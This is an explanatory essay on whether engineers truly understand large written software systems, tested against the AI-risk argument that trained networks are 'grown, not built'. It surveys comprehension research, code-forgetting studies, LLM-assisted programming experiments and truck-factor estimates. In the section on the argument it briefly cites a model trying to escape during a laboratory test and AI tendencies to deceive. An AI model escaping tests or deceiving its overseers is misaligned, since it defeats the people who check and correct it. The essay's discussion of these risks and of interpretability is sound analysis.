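# How Well Engineers Understand Large Conventional Software Systems

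## The claim that written software is understood and trained networks are not

Large software systems, such as operating systems, web browsers and the programs behind banks and airlines, consist of instructions that people wrote in programming languages, often over decades and in teams of hundreds or thousands. How well the engineers who maintain these systems understand them is an old question in software engineering, and in the 2020s it also came to matter in a debate about artificial intelligence. Neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, get their behaviour from an automatic process called training. People who warn about advanced AI often explain the danger by saying that engineers understand ordinary software because they design it, but do not understand neural networks because they only grow them. Most of the argument has been about the networks, and people usually treat the claim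 about ordinary software as obvious.

The best-known version of this contrast comes from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Amodei writes that when a video-game character speaks a line, or a delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, these things happen "because a human specifically programmed them in". When a language model summarizes a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it picked one word over another. Amodei calls this ignorance "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", and borrows Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built". Similarly, a gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis but does not control the plant's exact shape.

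Olah is a founder of interpretability, the research that tries to work out how a network computes its outputs by studying its insides. In a 2024 interview, printed in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he describes the network's layout as a scaffold and the training objective as the light toward which something grows. The trained network can write essays and translate, and nobody knows how to directly write a program that does those things.

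In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. The online companion page for its second chapter, "Grown, Not Crafted", contrasts AIs with "traditional handcrafted software". Another online supplement, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, makes the strongest claim about how well engineers understand written software, using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. According to the supplement, Deep Blue's engineers could have explained the entire meaning of every number in the program or produced by running it, and could have predicted with some confidence what changing that number would do. It adds that they would not have included a part without knowing what it did.

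The same supplement describes a demonstration by the research lab Transluce, in which a small language model answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The researchers found that some of its strongest internal signals related to dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. When they suppressed the signals for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky praised the work, then noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line Python program.

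Engineers can surely understand five lines of code. But people who contrast written software with trained networks base their view of software on small examples, such as a tip button, a short script, or a chess program with one purpose. An article in Lawfare describes traditional software in general as something "whose logic engineers can read line by line", and contrasts it with 500 billion numbers that nobody can read. Whether that description fits software as large as an operating system is a separate question.

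### How people write a program and how training makes a network

To build Amodei's tip button, a programmer at the delivery company writes a rule in a language such as Swift or C++. If the customer picks 15 percent, the rule multiplies the price of the meal by 0.15 and adds the result to the bill. The text of the rule is source code, and all of a system's source code together is its codebase. A processor can only run machine instructions, which are long strings of numbers, so a program called a compiler translates the source code into them. The result is called the binary. During translation, the compiler drops the comments and most of the names that the programmer chose for human readers.

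The tip rule is in a module, a part of the program that a programmer can ideally understand and change without reading the rest. Other modules use the rule through an interface, passing in a price and a percentage and getting back an amount. They don't need the details of the calculation. The program also has a specification, a separate statement of what it should do, which may be written in a document or exist only in people's heads. The specification might require that the whole tip go to the driver and that no tip be negative.

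A neural network needs ordinary software too, but that software is short and general. It multiplies and adds numbers in a fixed pattern. What the network does depends on the numbers, the weights, and no person chooses them. They start out random. During training the program feeds in a stretch of text, and the network computes a probability for every possible next word (strictly, for every token, which may be a piece of a word). If the word that really came next had probability *p*, the error is *L* = −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is close to one and grows as *p* shrinks. Calculus then gives, for each weight *w*, the slope ∂*L*/∂*w*: how fast the error would change if that one weight rose a little. The program moves each weight a small step against its slope,

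*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where η sets the size of the step, and goes on to the next text. It does this over trillions of words. Sean Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, compares the weights to knobs, like the one that sets the temperature of a shower, and the error decides which way and how far each knob turns. Later rounds of training, with instructions, human ratings and hard problems, turn the same knobs further.

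Trott likes the growth metaphor less than most, because it doesn't specify what people fail to understand. Engineers know what they trained the network to do and how the training works, and anyone can look up every weight if the weights are public. But engineers often do not know why the network picked up abilities that nobody trained it for, or how the weights produce those abilities.

### The argument

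Put in steps, the contrast supports an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers know what a piece of software does, because someone wrote each of its behaviours.
2. Nobody stands in that relation to the weights of a trained network.
3. So inspection can settle what written software will do, and it cannot settle what a trained system wants.

Soares gives the most concrete version of the conclusion, in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview. When a model tries to escape during a laboratory test, engineers cannot go through the code, find a line that sets escaping to true, and change it to false. Amodei reasons in the same way from opacity to risk: people who cannot see the mechanism cannot predict harmful behaviour well, and so struggle to rule it out. (Amodei adds that ordinary software will never develop a tendency to deceive, which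 is a further claim and needs its own argument.)

Few people dispute Premise 2. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote to the British Parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the opacity of AI models, but according to the supplement on expert understanding, a partner at the firm later admitted, when pressed, that this was untrue.

Premise 1 is less secure than it looks, because it conflates two claims: that a person wrote every line, and that a person intended every behaviour. Suppose the delivery company wrote its refund module years before it introduced tips. When a customer cancels an order, the app returns the price of the meal but keeps the tip. Nobody intended that behaviour, although people wrote every line involved. *AI Is Not Software* (2024), an essay that defends the contrast, holds that when software fails, it fails "in ways that are entirely determined by the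 human's instructions". The instructions did determine the outcome here, but nobody foresaw it. Once the customer complains, an engineer can open the refund code and find the cause in minutes. That is one kind of understanding. Others are predicting the behaviour, changing it without breaking something else, knowing why the code has the form it has, and showing that the app can never keep a tip it should return. Step 3 requires much more than finding the cause afterwards, because it needs prediction and, for safety, proof that certain things cannot happen.

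### The objection that nobody understands large software either

In January 2023, the computer scientist Matt Welsh published "The End of Programming" in Communications of the ACM. Welsh expected trained AI systems to replace most of the software that people write, as the magazine recalled in *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding*. Welsh also remarked in passing that nobody really understands how large AI models work. W.B. Langdon replied in the magazine's letters column (2023) that the same is already true of large computer systems. No one person understands them, and "no team of people understands them" either. Staff leave, the team that wrote a system may no longer exist, and the team that maintains it never knew all of it. Such systems can exceed a billion lines of code, and people use them every day and profit from them.

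The figure is realistic. The source code of Linux, the operating-system kernel that runs most servers and every Android phone, passed 40 million lines in early 2025, counting comments and blank lines. Chromium, the open-source project underneath Google's Chrome browser, has more than 30 million. Google's engineers put the company's main shared repository at about two billion lines in 2015. Someone who read a line a second, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need more than five years to read the Linux kernel, and its developers release a new version every nine or ten weeks. Google's code as it stood in 2015 would take close to 280 years. Engineers can therefore read any line of such a system, but they cannot read all of it.

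DeepSeek-V3, a language model whose weights the Chinese company DeepSeek published in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, which can be treated here as weights. That is some 17,000 times the number of lines in the kernel, but the ratio doesn't measure how much harder the model is to understand, because lines and weights are different kinds of units. A person wrote each line of code to do a job, using names that hint at the job, and deleting a line at random will often stop the program from compiling. A weight is a number in a very large sum. It has no name, and changing one at random usually makes no visible difference. A running kernel also uses only a small part of its code, since much of the rest consists of drivers for hardware the machine doesn't have, whereas DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its weights for every token it produces. Even a short program may not be fully understood.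 A program that searches for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture about whole numbers can be ten lines long and easy to read, yet nobody can say whether it will ever stop.

In a reply that appeared under Langdon's letter, Welsh granted that modern software is incredibly complex, but wrote that people can still "directly inspect and understand the source code", by hand or with analysis tools, unless its programmers set out to make it unreadable. Welsh described a large model as just a mass of numbers, and compared reading them to trying to follow a brain's thoughts by looking at its wiring under an electron microscope.

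Langdon's letter says that nobody does understand the whole, while Welsh's says that anybody could come to understand a part. Both can be true, and if they are, premise 1 has to change from "engineers know what the software does" to "engineers can find out what a given piece of it does". This weaker premise is much easier to defend, but it leaves open how far knowledge of the pieces adds up to knowledge of the whole.

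Welsh also compares source code, which is written for people to read, with weights, which have no human-readable form. A compiled binary looks like a mass of numbers too. In the Lex Fridman interview, Olah likens a network's weights to a binary and its internal activity to the computer's memory, and he describes interpretability as reverse engineering. Networks differ from most binaries, however, in having no source code. The nearest equivalent, according to *AI Is Not Software*, is the training data together with the training algorithm, and developers who want to change a finished model seldom go back to those, but instead train it further or reword its instructions.

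Langdon's objection concerns breadth, in that there is too much code for the people available. Surfing Complexity's *Nobody knows how the whole system works* (2026) restates it in terms of depth. An engineer may know an application well but know little about how the Java virtual machine underneath it reclaims unused memory, less about the order in which an ARM processor lets its cores see each other's writes, and nothing about the transistors. The blog's author recalls that Brendan Gregg, a colleague at Netflix, kept asking job candidates deeper questions until they ran out of answers, to see whether they would admit it or bluff. Everyone's knowledge runs out at some layer, but this weakens premise 1 less than Langdon's objection does, since someone else presumably knows the layer below, and engineers have always relied on that. It does refute the idea that any single person understands an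 ordinary program at every layer.

People described software as grown before they described neural networks that way. In his 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet", Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote that programs had become too complicated to specify accurately in advance and too complex to build without faults. He noted that the brain is "grown, not built", and said that software should be too. His wording is almost the same as Olah's, but he meant only that programmers should get a skeleton running first, with empty stubs for the functions, and then fill in the stubs one at a time. *Growing Software*, a recent commentary, points out that this is still deliberate engineering, unlike breeding the woolliest sheep and accepting whatever other traits come along. That seems right, so Brooks's essay gives little support to the view that programmers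 grow code the way training grows networks. His reason for the advice is a bigger problem for premise 1. If nobody can write down beforehand what a large system should do, then nobody ever decided on many of its behaviours.

People who accept that nobody understands large software draw opposite conclusions about AI. Which conclusion is better depends on how engineers work without understanding the whole system and whether the same methods work on trained networks.

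One reassuring conclusion is that civilization already runs on systems nobody understands, so it could add one more kind. Langdon's letter suggests something similar, although it is about economic benefits rather than safety. An engineer commenting under *AI Is Not Software* describes how this could work. Every component of a control system has some chance of failing, so designers measure that chance and add spares until the total risk is low enough. Tesla's Cybertruck, for example, has two steering motors with two controllers and two power supplies. In the engineer's account, an AI model would be one more unreliable part, and ordinary software around it would take over when the model met something unfamiliar. The essay's author replied that the same could be said of a factory or a construction project, and that engineers who treat AI as software keep missing problems specific to AI. Spares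 also make a system far safer only if they fail independently, and two copies of the same network, given the same input, will tend to make the same mistake.

On Clearer Thinking, Soares quotes a saying among computer scientists that there are two ways to make software look as if it works: make it very simple, or make it so complicated that nobody can tell why it doesn't. Soares uses the saying against AI, but it is about ordinary programs and goes back to Tony Hoare's 1980 Turing Award lecture. By quoting it, Soares in effect admits that people can also lose track of code they wrote themselves. The alarming conclusion that they therefore have little hope of understanding networks requires a reason to think that the remedies for bad code fail on networks. *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, a research roadmap for 2025, offers the reason that programmers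 even at Oracle, the database company, can test each small part of the code in isolation, while nobody knows how to do that with the parts of a neural network. The roadmap also describes a problem familiar to anyone who has maintained an old codebase, which is that fixing one failed evaluation of a model often breaks others, with no way to predict when.

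## What it means to understand a program

An engineer who traces a missing refund to the right lines of code understands something about the delivery app, but may not know what else those lines will do. People use the word "understand" for at least five different abilities, and a programmer can have some of them without the others, even for a very short piece of code. Suppose a wholesaler's billing program contains this function, written in Python:

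```python
def discount(customer, total):
    if customer == "trade" and total >= 487:
        return total * 0.10
    if total >= 100:
        return total * 0.03
    return 0
```

Trade customers get 10 percent off orders of €487 or more. Any other order of €100 or more gets 3 percent off, and smaller orders get no discount.

A trade customer complains that an order of €480 earned only 3 percent. A programmer who has never seen the function can work out in seconds that this happened because 480 is less than 487. Finding the cause of a behaviour after someone has observed it is *explanation after the fact*.

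*Prediction* means saying in advance what the system will do in a case nobody has tried. The programmer can work out the discount on any order, but only if someone thinks of that order. For example, a trade order of €486 costs €471.42 after the discount, while one of €487 costs €438.30. The function's author may never have noticed that a customer can save €33 by adding a €1 box of staples to the first order.

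*Safe change* means changing one behaviour without accidentally changing others. Suppose the company decides to give trade customers a 12 percent discount. The edit is quick, but the monthly sales report, in another file, might calculate list prices by dividing what trade customers paid by 0.9. The edit would then make the report wrong, and nothing in the function shows that the report depends on the discount.

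*Knowledge of reasons* means knowing why a part exists and why it was written the way it was. Here, that includes knowing why the function uses the number 487. A courier may once have delivered free above that amount, or someone may have mistyped 478. The function works the same way in both cases, so reading it more carefully won't show which explanation is right.

*Exclusion* means showing that the system cannot do a certain thing. This function can never return more than 10 percent of a positive total, because it has only three ways to finish, returning 10 percent, 3 percent or zero. That argument covers every possible order, which testing could never do. It doesn't cover the whole billing program, where another function may subtract a coupon afterwards.

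A newcomer can therefore explain the function, predict it and rule out some behaviours within a minute or two, without knowing the reasons behind it. The person who wrote it ten years ago may remember the courier's contract but none of the numbers. Claims about understanding often treat these abilities as one. For instance, the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book combines knowledge of reasons with prediction when it describes Deep Blue's engineers.

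### Naur's theory of the program, and whether programs die

The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers build up as they write a program, rather than the program itself. He called this understanding a theory, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's sense, someone who has a theory can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say which part of the real world each piece of code deals with, why each piece is the way it is, and how best to change the program to meet a new demand.

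Naur thought documents could never fully convey this knowledge. To change a program to meet a new demand, a programmer has to see which existing facility the demand resembles. Naur held that nobody can reduce such resemblances to rules, any more than they can the resemblance between two faces or tunes.

His main example is a compiler. One team, group A, had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group A supplied the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice. Several times, group B proposed additions that ignored facilities the compiler already had, although the documentation discussed those facilities at length. Members of group A spotted the problem at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without help from group A. After about ten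 years, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible but haphazard additions had made it useless.

Naur's other example is an industrial monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. The programmers who had worked on it since the design stage diagnosed faults from their own knowledge and the annotated code, and could not think of any further document that would help them. Programmers who ran the system at particular sites had the documentation and full guidance, but kept getting stuck on problems that the first group solved easily.

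Naur concluded from this that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur called it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from the documentation alone, and thought a new team should usually throw the code away and solve the problem from scratch. But he expected that completely dead programs would rarely need reviving, because new programmers would almost always know something of the old theory. He also made the weaker claim that revival is costly, rather than impossible, and likely to produce a theory different from the original.

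Group B was highly motivated and had plenty of documents, so the compiler example is good evidence that the documents left something out. But group A had known the compiler for much longer, so the example doesn't show whether group B lacked knowledge that text can never convey or had not yet had time to learn what the documents could teach. Both examples are anecdotes that Naur either lived through or heard from people who did. He complained that nobody had tested programming methods in properly controlled experiments, but he had no such experiment to support his own view.

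The software engineer Goedecke replied in *In defense of not understanding your codebase* (2026) that Naur was "dead wrong" about starting again. A large system with users contains thousands of odd cases, and even a team that knew it intimately could not reproduce them all. Successful rewrites replace one isolated chunk at a time, so the team has to be able to change the old system anyway. Abandoned codebases are common at big companies, where a few badly timed resignations can leave nobody who knows a system, and engineers often revive them. Goedecke has done it by following one operation through the code from start to finish and then branching out with careful changes.

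Goedecke adds that everyone who works on a large enough system has a partly wrong theory of it and must make educated guesses and deal with the consequences. Naur may have been right about smaller programs. GCC, a widely used compiler, grew from about 100,000 lines in 1987 to more than 14 million in 2015.

Goedecke also relies on personal experience, but the claim needs less evidence, because a few revived programs are enough to show that revival is possible. Besides reading documentation, engineers who revive a program run it, change it and watch what happens. Naur's argument about documents doesn't rule out learning that way. So Goedecke makes a good case that a new team can regain the ability to explain a system's behavior after the fact, and to predict its behavior and change it safely well enough to keep it useful. Naur's advice to discard the code therefore looks like bad advice for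 large systems.

It is less clear that a new team can recover the original reasons. New owners of the billing program could use experiments to find out everything the €487 threshold does and still have to guess why that amount was chosen. Naur seems to be right on this narrower point, at least where nobody wrote the reason down.

### How programmers read code, and how researchers measure what they understood

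Researchers who study program comprehension distinguish two main ways of reading code. In *bottom-up* comprehension, a programmer reads statement by statement and groups what they read into larger and larger units. In the discount function, they would work through each comparison, group the comparisons into a trade discount and an ordinary one, and then combine those into a pricing rule. In *top-down* comprehension, the programmer starts with a guess and checks it against the code. Someone who sees the name `discount` may guess that bigger orders get bigger discounts, and look for the thresholds.

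According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026), top-down reading is more efficient than bottom-up reading but depends on knowledge the programmer already has, and in practice people switch between the two. *GazePrinter* (Kuang, Söderberg and colleagues, 2026) suggests that programmers may read a short program bottom-up regardless, but in a large one tend to mix strategies or read *as needed*, looking only at code relevant to their task. As-needed reading often leaves them with a partial understanding, which fits Goedecke's account of work at big companies.

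Nobody can observe understanding directly, so researchers give people tasks and record their speed and accuracy. It takes little effort to compute complexity scores from the code with software, but Lehmen and colleagues note that these scores are at best weakly related to how people perform.

It is not obvious which tasks measure understanding well. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) checked this by first asking five professional engineers to rank eight short Java methods by how hard they were to understand. The engineers ranked the methods in three rounds and read each other's reasons between rounds. They contradicted each other on 13 of the 28 pairs of methods at the start and on 4 at the end. Then 44 students did common comprehension tasks on the same methods, which gave 14 measures of difficulty.

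To compare each measure with the engineers' ranking, Arvan and colleagues used a statistic called Kendall's τ. Leaving ties aside, it is

τ = (*C* − *D*) / *N*,

where *C* is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, *D* the number they put in opposite orders, and *N* the number of pairs. The best measure was the time students took to work out what a method would return for a given input, with τ = 0.86. That is what 26 pairs in the same order and 2 in the opposite order would give. Students' own ratings of how hard a method was to understand reached 0.50. Questions about the form of the code, such as whether a certain name appears in a condition, did worst, and the accuracy of students' answers to them gave −0.37.

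Arvan and colleagues used only eight methods of about 20 lines, and the ranking rests on the opinions of five people. They tested whether a measure can distinguish hard code from easy code, and a measure that does this well may still be poor at distinguishing a person who understands the code from one who doesn't. They also counted the tasks used in earlier studies. In 30 studies people had to determine a program's output, which is prediction, and in 9 they had to find a bug, which is close to explanation after the fact. Only 4 studies had them extend the code and 3 had them refactor it (reorganize it without changing what it does), both of which require safe change. One study asked whether the code was correct, and none of the task types is about why its programmers wrote it as they did. The experimental literature therefore provides little evidence about knowledge of reasons or exclusion.

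### How developers forget their own code

Programmers hold the theory Naur describes in memory, and they can forget it. For *Do You Remember This Source Code?* (2018), Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues surveyed developers from ten open-source projects. Each developer named a file they had worked on and, without looking at it, rated how well they still knew it, from 1 (barely remembering its purpose) to 9 (knowing its purpose, use and structure). The researchers then compared the ratings with the project's records of who had changed the file and when.

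They tested a formula that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus proposed for memory in the nineteenth century,

*R* = e^(−*t*/*s*),

where *R* is the share a person still remembers after *t* days and *s* is the strength of the memory. With *s* = 1, a person keeps 37 percent after one day. With *s* = 3, it takes three days to fall that far. In general half is gone after about 0.7 × *s* days.

The curve fitted the developers' answers well only when other influences were absent. Developers felt they knew a file better if they had edited it on more days or written more of it, and the correlations were moderate to strong. Those who kept track of other people's changes to their files did not report knowing the files any better, which surprised the researchers.

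These are self-ratings from 60 people, and they may be too generous. Krüger and colleagues received 78 responses and excluded some because the developer was badly wrong about the file's length or the date of the last edit. This was a sensible check for careless answers, but it may also have removed some of the people who had forgotten the most. In later interviews about smaller systems, Krüger and Hebig, in *What developers (care to) recall*, found that developers rated their own knowledge lower as they reflected on their system. The same developers considered the architecture and the intent of the code most important to remember, and they were better at recalling what they considered important. If that holds more widely, developers may still remember some of the reasons behind code they wrote after they have forgotten its details.

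### Code people wrote, code they generated and code they never saw

Programmers can now produce working code without writing it, so researchers have a new way to test Naur's idea that people build their theory by programming. The most direct test, *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, November 2026), recruited 38 students, academics and professional developers in Germany, of whom 35 finished. It used a crossover design, in which each participant goes through every condition and serves as their own comparison.

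The study used three small programming tasks, each requiring a single Java method. One removed the last line break from a text, one turned percentages into grades, and one calculated invoices from customer type and order size, much like the discount rule above. Each participant wrote one method alone and another with a chatbot, a version of the open model Qwen3-32B that the researchers ran themselves. For the remaining task, they only read the description. The researchers varied the order and which task went with which condition. A method had to pass the researchers' tests before the participant could move on.

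Participants did not know that the study was about comprehension. After an interview, the researchers showed them all three methods again, this time with planted mistakes, such as a number off by one, a reversed condition or a plus changed to a minus. The self-written and generated methods had four mistakes each. The unseen method, which the researchers had prepared, had five, so that participants could not count on a fixed number.

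| | Self-written | Generated | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted mistakes found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time before submitting | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per mistake found, adjusted | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Marked lines that were not mistakes | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Participants were about 20 percent faster with code they had written than with code they had generated, and found about 11 percent more of the mistakes. This is the study's main result, but it is fairly fragile. After adjusting for the task, the order and the participants' experience, Oertel and colleagues estimated that participants spent 22 percent less time per mistake on code they had written, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 1 to 38 percent.

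The gap between generated and unseen code is much larger and more certain. Participants needed less than half as long per mistake in code they had generated as in code they had never seen, and the interval for that saving runs from about 40 to 62 percent. Unseen code took them 2.7 times as long as their own code. Prompting a model, checking its answer and fitting it in evidently teaches people a good deal about the result. The researchers had also used a model to write two of the three unseen methods, so the difference can't come from human authors writing more clearly. One participant found the unseen code easier than the generated code and thought this was because a human had written it, but a model had written both.

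The unseen condition matters most for large systems, since an engineer who joins an old project starts with code that other people wrote. Reading such code works, because people found two thirds of the mistakes in about four minutes with only a description to compare it with. But they missed the other third even though they were reading only a single method, and about one in eight of the lines they marked contained no mistake.

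The experiment partly measured memory. Participants said they had found 59 percent of the mistakes in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34 percent in the generated code. Someone who remembers typing a plus sign will notice a minus without understanding the formula. Given what Krüger and colleagues found about forgetting, people's advantage with their own code might well shrink after a few months. Finding planted mistakes also doesn't test whether people can change the code safely or explain why it was written that way.

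Participants finished programming in under 15 minutes with the chatbot, compared with nearly 25 without it, but spent half a minute longer looking for mistakes. That is a good result for tasks this small, apart from the mistakes they missed. Participants who pasted in the task description and kept most of the lines the chatbot generated were slower to find mistakes afterwards. Ten participants admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one described the procedure as "tests pass, zap, done".

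Other recent experiments mostly point the same way. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Half worked with an agent that edited their files, and half with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. The students with the agent finished faster and more accurately, but did much worse on questions about what their code contained and what its parts were for. The groups did not clearly differ on questions about what would happen if a certain line changed. The agent may harm some kinds of understanding but not prediction, though Balepur and colleagues also suspect that those questions were too easy. When both groups then had to extend their pages without the agent, they did about equally well, because the agent's users started from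 better code but understood it less.

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar web application, first without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and then with it. With Copilot, the students passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests instead of 4.2 and finished the first part of the task in half the time. Their comprehension scores were 52 percent without Copilot and 48 percent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Scores might have been expected to rise, since everyone used Copilot second, when they already knew the application a little. But 15 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Oertel and colleagues report that a study of 21 participants by Alakmeh and colleagues also found no major difference in comprehension.

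Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied how engineers learn a new tool, not how well they understand their own programs. In their experiment, 52 mostly junior engineers completed two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew, and then took a quiz. Those with an AI assistant scored 17 percent lower and were not significantly faster, as InfoQ (2026) reported. Engineers who used the assistant to ask about concepts scored 65 percent or more, while those who let it write the code scored below 40 percent. But the engineers chose how to use it, so those who asked about concepts may simply have been keener to learn. According to The Decoder, the engineers without an assistant ran into more errors, which apparently helped them understand the library. Some of Oertel's participants also thought their own mistakes had helped them, by teaching them where to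 look.

On the whole, these experiments support a modest version of Naur's view. People usually understand code better when they do the work themselves, but they also learn something from code they only prompted for, and they can learn a fair amount from code that is entirely new to them.

All of the experiments use small tasks. Oertel and colleagues asked for one method at a time, and the students in Balepur's study wrote three short files. The largest program, used by Qiao and colleagues, had 3,818 lines, about one ten-thousandth of the Linux kernel. Participants spent an hour or two on it, whereas maintainers spend years on a program. Three participants in Oertel's study saw little or no difference between their own code and generated code at this size, but expected the difference to grow with the size of the task, which none of these experiments tested.

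## How knowledge of a very large codebase is divided among people

In the comprehension experiments, each participant worked alone on one small program. A system with tens of millions of lines has hundreds or thousands of maintainers, each of whom has read only a little of it. People who say that nobody understands such a system may mean that no one person understands all of it, that no group does even when its members pool their knowledge, or that some parts are understood by nobody. In the letter, Langdon claimed that no person understands large systems and that no team does either, but these two claims need different evidence.

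The size of a very large codebase is nearly enough to support the claim that no one person understands all of it. Nobody could finish reading the Linux kernel, for example, before its developers had changed it many times.

The claim that a group doesn't understand its system is harder to establish. Suppose one engineer at the delivery company knows that a cancelled order refunds only the price of the meal, and another knows that the app records tips separately. Neither knows that customers who cancel lose their tips, but they would work it out if they talked. Logicians say that a group has distributed knowledge of whatever follows from its members' combined knowledge, even if no one has drawn the conclusion. To show that a group lacks understanding, one would have to find a question about the system that its members cannot answer together without going back to the code.

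Showing that nobody understands a part of the codebase would require asking everyone who might understand it. Whether anyone does also depends on what counts as understanding, since people can often fix a module without knowing why it exists.

### What engineers mean by understanding a system

For *Understanding Large-Scale Software* (2019), Levy and Feitelson interviewed 11 developers, managers and architects for about an hour each. Most had well over ten years of experience. The researchers asked what it means to understand a function, a class (a group of functions that share data), a package (a group of classes that other programs can reuse) and a whole system.

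Most participants said that understanding a function means knowing what goes in and what comes out, which Levy and Feitelson call *black-box* comprehension. For the wholesaler's discount function, this means knowing that it takes a customer type and a total and returns a discount. *White-box* comprehension is knowing how the function works out the discount, including the €487 threshold. Participants thought that black-box comprehension is usually enough to use a component, but that maintaining one requires white-box comprehension.

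Participants described understanding a system as knowing what its modules are, how data flows between them, what the system is for, and why it has these modules and not others. An architect can know all this without having read much of the code. One participant had founded a software company on an architectural idea and taken no part in writing the program. In this sense, one person can understand a very large system. But most participants said that a person also needs to know some of the low-level details, because these can affect the overall structure.

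Knowledge of a system's architecture doesn't seem to be widely shared. Participants rated statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The statement that everyone in a development group is familiar with the architecture averaged −0.78, and the statement that documents define the architecture averaged −0.91.

Some participants added a deeper level, which Levy and Feitelson call *unboxable* comprehension. It means knowing the assumptions and intentions of whoever wrote the code, which nobody can reconstruct from the code itself. This is close to knowing why the code is the way it is, and a project loses that knowledge when a developer leaves without documenting it well. One participant, a well-known open-source developer, said there are parts of the code that "nobody knows very well today". The team could still fix bugs there, but nobody understood the philosophy behind the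 module. So when engineers say that nobody understands a part, they may mean that the reasons for it are lost, even though they can still explain its behaviour and repair it.

Participants also said they prefer to understand only as much as they have to. They choose an outside library by its popularity or its author's reputation and then learn only its interface. Some rely on automated tests to check whether a change broke anything, and one described them as automated understanding.

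Interviews with eleven people from a few companies in one country can show what engineers mean by understanding a system, but not how common forgotten modules are. The interviewer was also an architect with close ties to the participants, which may have led them to talk more about architecture.

### Why simple questions about a product need research

Goedecke reports in *Nobody knows how large software products work* that at large technology companies, often only a handful of people can say how many plans the company sells, or whether a certain type of user has access to a certain feature. Sometimes nobody can, and an engineer has to investigate.

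Goedecke argues that large products are hard to understand because some features affect every other feature. If a company lets customers run the product on their own servers, translates it, or lets large organizations control what their employees may do, every later feature has to work with all of these. Nobody decides what each combination should do. Many behaviours come from several default choices acting together, with little or no intent behind them, so people who try to document the product are discovering how it works for the first time. They also have to write faster than their colleagues change it.

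The number of combinations grows very quickly. If each of *n* options can be on or off, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of options, *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples, and 2^*n* ways to set all of them. Twenty options give 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,576 combinations, so a team could discuss every pair but not every combination. A computer testing one combination per second would need 12 days for 20 options and about 35,000 years for 40.

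The difficulty is smaller than these numbers suggest, because most options are independent of each other and a question usually concerns only one combination. Suppose a customer in Germany who runs the product on their own server asks whether they can export invoices. If the export code checks three of the 20 options, it has at most eight cases, and only one applies to this customer. An engineer can find the code with a text search, follow the branch for that case and ignore the other 17 options. This is harder when an option acts indirectly, for instance by changing data that the export code reads later. Goedecke says engineers then try the case in a test environment, or force a check to return true and see what happens.

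Engineers can therefore predict most cases when asked, although nobody has worked out the answers in advance. The same method can't show that something never happens. A promise that no customer can ever export another customer's invoices must hold for all 1,048,576 combinations, including the ones nobody thought to ask about.

Goedecke's evidence is personal experience, but other practitioners report the same thing. hpc.social's *Large software systems* describes it at several organizations and adds that engineers often have to talk to the relevant teams as well, because they can't learn enough about intent and history from the code.

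### How many people a project can afford to lose

A project's *truck factor*, or bus factor, is the smallest number of people who would have to leave (or be hit by a truck) to put the project in serious trouble. This worry predates most of the research. In 1994 a member of the Python mailing list reported a meeting where people objected to using Python because it depended so much on its creator, Guido van Rossum.

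Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimated the number from commits, the recorded changes to a project's files. For each file, they gave each developer a score for degree of authorship,

DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × *FA* + 0.164 × *DL* − 0.321 × ln(1 + *AC*),

where *FA* is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, *DL* is the number of changes the developer made to it, and *AC* is the number other people made. The weights came from earlier experiments. A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than three quarters of the highest score anyone has for it.

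Suppose Alice created a file and changed it ten times, and Bob changed it five times. Alice scores 5.46 and Bob 3.34. Bob's score is 61 percent of Alice's, so only Alice counts as an author. If Bob makes 15 more changes, Alice's score falls to 5.05, Bob's rises to 5.80, and both count as authors.

A program then removes the developer who is an author of the most files, and repeats this until fewer than half of the files have an author left. The number of developers removed is the truck factor.

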